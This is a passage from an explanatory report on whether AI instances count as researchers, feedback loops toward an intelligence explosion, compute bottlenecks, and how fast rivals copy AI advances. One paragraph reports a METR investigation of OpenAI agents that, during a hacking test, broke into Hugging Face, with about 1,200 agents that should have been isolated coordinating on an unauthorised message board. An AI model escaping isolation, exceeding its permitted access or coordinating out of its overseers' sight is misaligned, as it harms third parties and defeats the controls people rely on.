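| What GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people eight hours | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which compares computing power with that of the human brain, would give only about 100,000. The software tasks are the best basis of the three because they allow a comparison of finished work, but they cover only one kind of work, and only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not have filled the jobs of 7 million people. Most of those tokens also went to ChatGPT's users, not to research. Still, the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them, so even a small part of 7 million would have been a large addition.

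### Hours and speed

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once, where an agent is an instance that works continuously through a task with tools such as a programming environment. Li and Bye started from the memory chips that manufacturers will ship up to the end of 2027, because memory limits how many AI processors can be built, and multiplied the number of processors by the number of agents each can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use the best current models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a normal 40-hour working week, so together these agents supply the hours of 140 to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about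 1.9 billion agents.

No single company will own all these chips, and research is only one use for them. If a company had a tenth of them and used a tenth of those for research, its AI instances would work as many hours as 1.4 to 7 million researchers. Delays in building data centres would lower the figure.

According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of instances at any fixed level of ability rises even faster, because the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combined trends of this kind and estimated that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. This estimate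 compares growth rates, so AI may still have been doing only a small share of the world's thinking.

Some forecasts also multiply by speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Each copy would think at 500 words a second, which the forecast puts at 50 times human speed. The same output would be nearly 80 times human speed using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for a human. Words are a crude unit, because a model may need many more of them than a person to reach the same conclusion.

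Multiplying copies by speed also treats speed and numbers as interchangeable. If everybody in a society worked 50 times as fast, and nothing held them up, they would make fifty years of progress in one year. Having 50 times as many researchers would have the same effect only if λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 1. If λ is 0.5, progress would be only about seven times as fast. So a million copies working at 50 times normal speed may achieve much more than 50 million working at normal speed. This advantage shrinks when researchers have to wait for experiments.

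### Numbers in use in 2026

Companies already run large numbers of agents for research. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That many agents running around the clock work as many hours as about 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. At OpenAI in the same month, agents worked 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents there had worked fewer hours than people.

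If an hour of an agent's work were equal to an hour of a researcher's, Anthropic would have had one of the largest research staffs in the world. But Anthropic found no area of its AI research and development in which its model Claude worked fully autonomously. It rated 26 per cent of the work as work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

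### What exact copying changes

A model's skills are in its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Copying the file that stores them copies the skills perfectly. In Henrich's equation, α (the average loss in copying) becomes zero, so a single stored file is enough to preserve a skill, with no minimum number of learners.

However, β, the spread of results, also becomes zero. Exact copies never do better or worse than the original, so a million of them preserve a skill without improving it. Improvement has to come from what instances discover while they work, or from training a new model.

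Knowledge that an instance gains while working is much harder to pass on than knowledge already in the model's parameters. If an instance spends a day working out why an experiment keeps failing, the explanation is only in the text it is processing, and disappears at the end of the session unless the instance writes it down or the developer uses it in training. Other instances then have to find any notes and understand them correctly. α is therefore close to zero for the skills that every copy starts with, but not for the new knowledge that research produces. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of instances could learn from their work and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, but developers would first have to solve this problem.

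Exact copies of a model are all equally able, so copying also avoids the decline in average talent that occurs when a human profession grows a hundredfold and has to take on less talented people. A developer can test many versions of a model and copy only the best one.

### How much copies differ

Copies with the same abilities may also have the same ideas. Suppose a single attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, and a million instances each make one attempt. Whether any of them solves it depends on how many of the attempts are really different.

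| A million instances | Effective population | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| All try independently | 1,000,000 | practically 100% |
| They use only 50 different approaches | 50 | 39% |
| All repeat the same attempt | 1 | 1% |

Real instances are somewhere between the extremes. A model chooses its words partly at random, so two instances rarely give identical answers to a difficult question, but differently worded answers can express the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The models came from several developers, so a company cannot count on getting many more ideas by renting its competitors' models.

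This is good evidence that models repeat themselves when given the same short request, but writing a metaphor is very different from doing a research project. Instances that have read different papers or are looking at different experimental results have more reason to disagree. A user can also tell each instance to try something different. One instance can list a hundred approaches and assign each to a different copy, a division of work that researchers with competing careers rarely manage. But such instructions can only spread the instances over approaches the model can think of, so adding copies doesn't help if the solution requires an idea that no copy would have.

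Similarity between instances is a bigger problem when they check one another's work, because a reviewer that is a copy of the author is likely to miss the same mistakes. If N judges make errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average of a million judges is therefore only as accurate as that of about ten independent judges if ρ is 0.1, or about two if ρ is 0.5.

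Copies also matter less for recombination than people do, because they all start with the same ideas. One person may know metals and another glue, but a large language model has read about both. A single instance therefore starts with more ideas to combine than a whole village. A second instance adds no new ideas, only more time to try combinations. That time can be very valuable. A model that knew a million ideas could form about 500 billion pairs, and a million instances that each tested a different pair every day would need almost 1,400 years to test them all.

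### Experiments with groups of agents

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had language models play a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Groups whose members changed contacts did better than groups in which everyone was always in contact with everyone else. Derex and Boyd had found the same with students. The models were much weaker than today's and the groups were small, but the result suggests that sharing everything immediately can narrow the search of AI groups too.

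Whether a team does better than a single agent depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and forms of teamwork. On a financial task that divides easily into parts, teams with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. So for some tasks λ would be negative at this scale. A sensible company would use one agent for such tasks, and would therefore gain nothing on them from having a million.

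Anthropic obtained a more favourable result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents working in parallel and sharing their findings closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on a research problem, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding agents. Measuring what the other eight contributed would require comparing the nine with a single agent given nine times as long.

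Much larger connected populations of agents have formed without anyone arranging them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Such wide participation in one project is consistent with the worry about sameness, although the agents had all been set similar tasks, which may also explain it.

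Nobody has published an experiment on a research group close to the size of those in the forecasts. In a July 2026 article that Epoch AI summarises, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Groups of people have the same difficulty. A large company needs managers and meetings, and hiring more people doesn't necessarily raise its output per employee.

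### The quality of the research

AI agents do best on tasks where success is easy to check. CORE-Bench, one such test, requires a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But scientists also have to decide what to investigate and whether a result means anything, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily checked answers leave this out.

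Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both results. A different developer's model did similarly on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, researchers may favour their own approach to a question, and newer models have come out since. Still, the agents could carry out research without producing research that experts accepted, a difference that a count of workers doesn't capture.

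Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had a better result with a more definite goal. They gave automated researchers ten specific failures to correct, and the agents mitigated all ten. Because the failures were already known, the agents didn't have to find a question worth asking.

OpenAI's figures show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25 per cent at writing the code for running models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

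Such mistakes limit how many agents are useful. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, an agent succeeds at it 35 per cent of the time, and a person needs an hour to check each attempt. In an eight-hour day, a supervisor can check eight attempts and will find about 2.8 good ones, which would have taken a person about 17 hours. The agents do the work of about two people per supervisor, and running a thousand more would add nothing until another person or a reliable program could check their work.

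A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much an agent's day of work was worth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the company's figures, reports that agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. When 101 research staff were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, their median answer was 40 per cent of their team. So 60 people with agents seemed to them about as good as 100 without. Those 60 people would have 342 agent-days a day in place of 40 colleagues, which makes one colleague's day worth about eight or nine agent-days. The choice was hypothetical and the staff like their tools, but their answers suggest that an agent's day is worth much less than a researcher's. The staff also credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models,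 though one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI had been very good at working through a long list of open problems and solving the easiest. He counted about fifty solved with AI assistance and six hundred still open. That count is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematics may suit AI better than most sciences because it needs no laboratory and a program can check a formal proof, so a very large number of attempts takes little human time.

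### Whether instances count as people

People who would count instances as researchers can argue that the idea production equation requires only that another unit of L produce more new technology, whether or not L is human. Scientific work is largely writing code, running tests, reading papers and trying variations, and every instance that does this competently frees a person or does work that nobody had time for. Copies can be useful without being original, as long as they divide the work. Human researchers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, yet nobody concludes that a thousand physicists are worth only one. The agents' weaknesses may also be temporary. At OpenAI, the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months, and once a model has good research judgment, every copy will have it.

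Those who disagree can answer that the people in history's large populations had different trades, lived in different places and noticed different things. Goodyear's accident with the stove, for example, helped him only because he already knew what was wrong with rubber. A million AI instances trained on the same texts are more like one well-read person with an enormous amount of time, who would finish every task she knew how to do but keep overlooking whatever she was inclined to overlook. On this view, we can learn little about AI from the evidence on islands and toolkits, because it concerns populations whose members differed.

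The two sides disagree mainly about what limits research. Instances should count for a lot if the limit is the number of attempts, but for much less if it is the number of different ideas or the judgment to choose between them. The evidence from 2026 supports counting them, at a discount, for well-defined work with results that are easy to check, but not yet as independent researchers who choose their own questions. An estimate such as 7 million workers therefore measures capacity for certain tasks, and using it as L in the equation would greatly exaggerate what the instances can do.

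With AI, an experimenter can measure λ in a way that was never possible with people, by creating two groups from one model that differ only in size. She could give 100 instances and 10,000 instances the same open questions and equipment, then ask experts to judge the results without knowing which group produced them. If the larger group made as much progress in one week as the smaller one made in ten, λ would be 0.5 for that model and that kind of research.

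## When AI research adds to the number of AI researchers

The calculations so far took the number of researchers as given. In Kremer's model, that number depends on technology, because better farming feeds more children, some of whom become inventors. AI research could contain a similar loop. If a developer halves the computing power that an instance needs, chips that ran 1,000 instances can run 2,000. Those instances may find further improvements, which would let the same chips run even more instances.

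The human feedback loop is stronger than the software one, but slower. In Kremer's Malthusian economy, doubling technology eventually raises the population eightfold, though this takes generations of births. Doubling software efficiency only doubles the number of AI instances, but it can do so on the day the developer installs the new software.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that the number of researchers is proportional to A^s, so that a 1 per cent improvement in technology brings about s per cent more researchers. Putting this into the idea production equation and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to

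A^(sλ + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if this exponent is above zero. For any φ below 1, that means

λ/(1−φ) > 1/s

In Kremer's model, s is 1/(1−η), or about 3, so the ratio on the left only has to exceed 1/3. In the software loop, A is the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets the amount of AI labour equal to computing power times efficiency, so s is 1 and the ratio has to exceed 1.

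Economists call this ratio the return to research. If it is 2, efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of research effort, as long as both grow steadily. The table shows how the growth rate of technology changes each time technology doubles.

| λ | φ | Return to research | Growth rate in Kremer's loop | Growth rate in the software loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1/3 | unchanged | × 0.25 |
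| 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | × 4 | unchanged |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | × 5.7 | × 1.4 |

With a return of 1/2, human history would have accelerated, while growth in the software loop would slow toward zero. So even if Kremer is right about the past, his evidence doesn't show that AI software would improve at an ever faster rate. With the values in the first row, which fit the American economy as a whole, the software loop's growth rate would fall by three quarters at every doubling. But returns differ greatly between fields. The same calculation gave about 5 for computer chips, so the answer for AI depends on measurements of AI software.

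*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine may do all the research on its successor and still make less progress each year, if the next improvement is hard enough to find. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't follow from a machine's ability to design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that, with an ultraintelligent machine, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

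### Estimates of the return in software

Earlier work considered AI's effect on the whole economy. The economist Wim Naudé cites Tom Davidson's 2021 report and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) for the claim that AI could make world output grow by 30 per cent a year or more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson studied only software. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of people improving it had grown. On a steady path, the ratio of these two growth rates equals λ/(1−φ). They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts λ/(1−φ) above 1.

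Later estimates leave the matter less clear. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. These figures give a return of 1.07, which he compares with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues.

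| Estimate | Field | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

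Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it, mainly because outsiders don't know how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the basic training of small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. With staff growing 2.4-fold, these rates imply returns of about 0.5 and 2.7.

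Counting only staff also overstates the return, because some of the progress came from the far greater computing power that AI companies gave their researchers over the same years. In the software loop the chips stay the same, so additional instances would achieve less than the staff figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power. They assume that research effort and efficiency each triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1.

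A small difference in the return has a very large effect on how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose AI does all the research and λ is 1. With a return of 1.07, the growth rate rises by less than 5 per cent each time efficiency doubles, and even after a thousandfold improvement it is only about 57 per cent higher. With a return of 1.89, it rises by 39 per cent at every doubling. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion covers both cases. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

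Acceleration can start so gently that people may not notice when the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size. But progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying chips, so people can't tell from the pace alone which side of the threshold AI research is on.

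### How long each round takes

In the equation, every improvement takes effect at once. Ord stresses that each round of a real loop takes time, as a human generation does. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and the first multiplies software efficiency by two, the second by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After a year, efficiency has risen 1,024-fold. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite. It could do so only if the rounds kept getting shorter, as the doubling times do on Kremer's curve.

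Growth would therefore slow once developers could no longer shorten the rounds. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can now take three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient software also shortens training. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to shorten a training run can't also use it to train a better model.

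The software loop is still fast by historical standards, since a round of three months is about a hundred times shorter than a human generation. Ord's argument counts much less against a few years of very fast progress than against a literal explosion to infinity, which he thinks nobody in the field expects.

### Work that stays slow

The derivation also assumed that AI does all of the research. If it does only part, the remaining work can limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 for programming and analysis and 20 for experiments that cannot be sped up. If AI makes the programming and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes 20 days, which is five times faster, and running more instances would not shorten it further. To make the project 100 times faster, AI would have to take over at least 99 per cent of the work.

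This calculation assumes that every task is needed in a fixed amount. Researchers can often do less of a slow task if they do more of a fast one, for instance by planning more carefully so that they need fewer experiments. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, a number that is zero when tasks come in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. When AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, his formula gives the same limit of five at an elasticity of zero, and a limit of about 62 at 0.61, the value he prefers. He took 0.61 from a model of the wider economy, so it is little more than a guess for AI laboratories.

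In his model, AI therefore has to take over new tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold it back, and become efficient quickly enough that the same chips can supply all the labour those tasks require. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed number of instances has to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculated that AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. If people still do 80 per cent of the work, three doublings leave them with about 5 per cent. On his figures, software improvements alone would double the horizon about every nine months, so three doublings would take a little over two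 years. The estimate depends heavily on whether the 96 test tasks represent the work of an AI company, including long projects and decisions about what to study.

When Tadepalli varied all his inputs over their plausible ranges, AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 per cent of cases and became efficient fast enough in 56 per cent. Both conditions held in 49 per cent. He warns that this last figure only reflects the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the computing power for experiments and for training new models, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

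### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so adding more researchers may leave them waiting for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this changes the condition for acceleration. If thinking can easily replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the return to research still has to exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two contribute equally, the return has to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, additional thinking eventually adds almost nothing, and progress accelerates only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which almost no evidence supports.

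Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Since 2014, computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies have bought much more of it per researcher. By this measure the elasticity is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, and an experiment on that scale became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

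The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

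The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, a great many AI instances can each test an idea with little computing power. Chan and colleagues say that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases and may find better methods. Forethought adds that efficient software reduces the computing power experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, the same efficiency gains also improve the leading models, so a test at the new frontier takes as many chips as before.

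Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the use of many instances together is limited by the available tools as well as by chips, because the tools at any moment determine how many researchers can work usefully at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out one change before they can design the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, raise the limit. If it rises as fast as the number of instances, the usual condition for acceleration is unchanged. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises slowly enough, automation leads to a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising. Trammell thinks that past growth provides little evidence about this limit, because researchers were usually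 scarcer than ways to use them.

A final bottleneck, the time it takes to test an idea, affects what kind of technology improves. Instances can check within hours whether a program runs faster, but a biologist may have to wait months for the result of an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that are enough for AI to improve its own software from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A company could have software a hundred times as efficient as its rival's but no better drugs, batteries or aircraft for some time afterwards.

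### The loop through chips and investment

A second loop raises the number of chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to run more instances. Investment would thus increase the number of AI researchers, as births increased the number of human inventors. Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in software also led to 2 per cent more chips. The number of instances would then rise by about 3 per cent, so s would be 3 and the return to research would have to exceed only 1/3, as in Kremer's model.

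This loop is slower, since people have to spend years building chip factories, data centres and power stations. It may still be more dependable than the software loop, because building another factory of a known type requires no new idea. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would be enough to accelerate progress at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 per cent for one in which it increases chip production. These figures are personal judgments. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, reach a similar ranking from theory. Machines that could build more machines would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, whereas automated research may not do so without automated production.

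The effects of the loops also add up, so no single loop has to be strong enough to produce explosive growth alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. As with Kremer's curve, this can only mean that growth becomes very fast before something outside the model stops it. They describe the simulation as simple, and its result depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing.

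Money could run short first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, but outside investors pay for much of their spending. If spending on AI starts at 1 per cent of an economy and triples every year, it exceeds the whole economy within five years, unless AI makes the economy grow at a comparable rate. Local opposition can also slow construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

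### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

AI companies greatly increased their use of AI in research during 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI work in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. These figures measure what goes into research, so they show that the companies expected AI to be useful, but not how much it sped up the research.

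Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the work itself. Chan and colleagues report that, by its own rating, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March. The rating weights each kind of task by the staff time it takes. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast overall. Claude also helps with much of the other work, so the true speed-up may be higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, which is consistent with a gain of this size.

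Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern among programmers elsewhere, with AI raising coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck argument predicts roughly this result if coding makes up a little over a third of the work on a release and the rest goes no faster. For the same reason, the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day is a poor measure of how fast the company's models improve.

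AI has also had trouble improving work that people have already refined extensively. The Decoder describes a test in which METR gave six models up to 10,000 dollars each to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The models started from a version that human contributors had highly optimised, and they added only small improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach. A better robot produces a burst of progress, which ends once it has picked the apples it can reach.

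However, there is evidence that AI's research judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models chose better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. If judgment keeps improving, it will stop being one of the slow tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues used figures of this kind to estimate whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measured models' ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, that 4.5-point gain must double research effort to keep progress from slowing, which means raising effort by about 15 per cent per point.

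The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the start, studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. By the end, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive, which is an increase of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent, so s in the condition above is about 0.56 instead of 1, and the return to research would have to exceed 1.8.

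By this estimate the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89 would have been just enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overstated their gain. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the return would have had to exceed about 3.6, higher than nearly every published estimate.

The average may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, research effort rose by about 19 per cent with each of those points, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a research note for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their software becomes more efficient and how they divide research spending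 between people, experiments and running AI instances.

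## Contact, copying and how long a technological lead lasts

A company whose AI makes ten years of progress in one year gets nine years ahead of its rivals only if they learn nothing from it. Rivals can usually learn a great deal by reading its papers, buying its products, hiring its staff and sometimes stealing its files. Copying a technique nearly always takes less work than discovering it, so how long the lead lasts depends on how quickly rivals can copy.

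### Knowing, using and producing

People can know how a technique works but lack the skills or institutions to use it. They can also use a product they cannot make. Making it requires materials and equipment as well as knowledge.

Japan copied European guns quickly. In 1543, Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima with matchlock guns. The local lord bought two, learned to shoot, and told a swordsmith to copy them. The smith could forge the barrel but not the screw that closed its rear end. According to the Japanese account, he learned to make the screw from a blacksmith who arrived on another Portuguese ship the next year. By 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga had at least a thousand gunners at the battle of Nagashino. Japan already had excellent metalworkers, and its warring lords badly wanted guns. But it had little saltpetre for gunpowder and had to keep importing it.

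The Ottoman Empire was much slower to take up printing. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz in the 1450s, and Jewish refugees from Spain had a press in Constantinople by 1493. Yet Ibrahim Müteferrika did not get permission to print books in Turkish there until 1727, more than 230 years after the knowledge and equipment had reached the capital. Historians disagree about why. Possible reasons include opposition from scribes, unease about printing religious books, the difficulty of setting type in Arabic script, and a shortage of readers.

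In AI, even a little knowledge can help a rival. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing how its performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson says he thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build. A company can rent a leading model without knowing how to make one, but only until the developer withdraws access. It can keep a model it downloads, but needs chips and electricity to run it and far more of both to train a successor.

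### How long countries took to adopt new technology

A country's *adoption lag* is the time between the invention of a technology and its arrival there. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer technologies for computing and sustainable energy and found an average of 41 years.

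Countries have adopted newer technologies sooner. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 per cent a year, halving in about 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. A few rich farmers may import tractors while everyone else still ploughs with oxen. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries' adoption lags have become more similar, but the gap in how widely they use each technology has grown. A later version of the paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), relates this gap to barriers to adoption and other distortions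 in the economy. On average, developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*.

These lags are averages over more than a hundred countries, including many that were poor, colonised or at war. The fastest followers needed much less time. Comparing the 45-year average with the lag of a few months between today's best AI developers would therefore overstate how much faster copying has become.

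### How far open models trail closed ones

Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, while most leading companies keep theirs closed. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best open and closed models on each day from January to late May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average. In an earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

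The four-month figure depends on two generous choices. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If they required a higher score, the lag would be six months. They also measure from the last day the best closed model was still at the open model's level, not from the day a closed model first reached it. For example, in April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored slightly higher than GPT-5, then eight and a half months old. Time since a closed model first reached a level, like those eight and a half months, is more relevant to how long a new ability stays exclusive.

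In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models' lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The longer task is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of this kind, but it is closer to research, which also consists of long projects.

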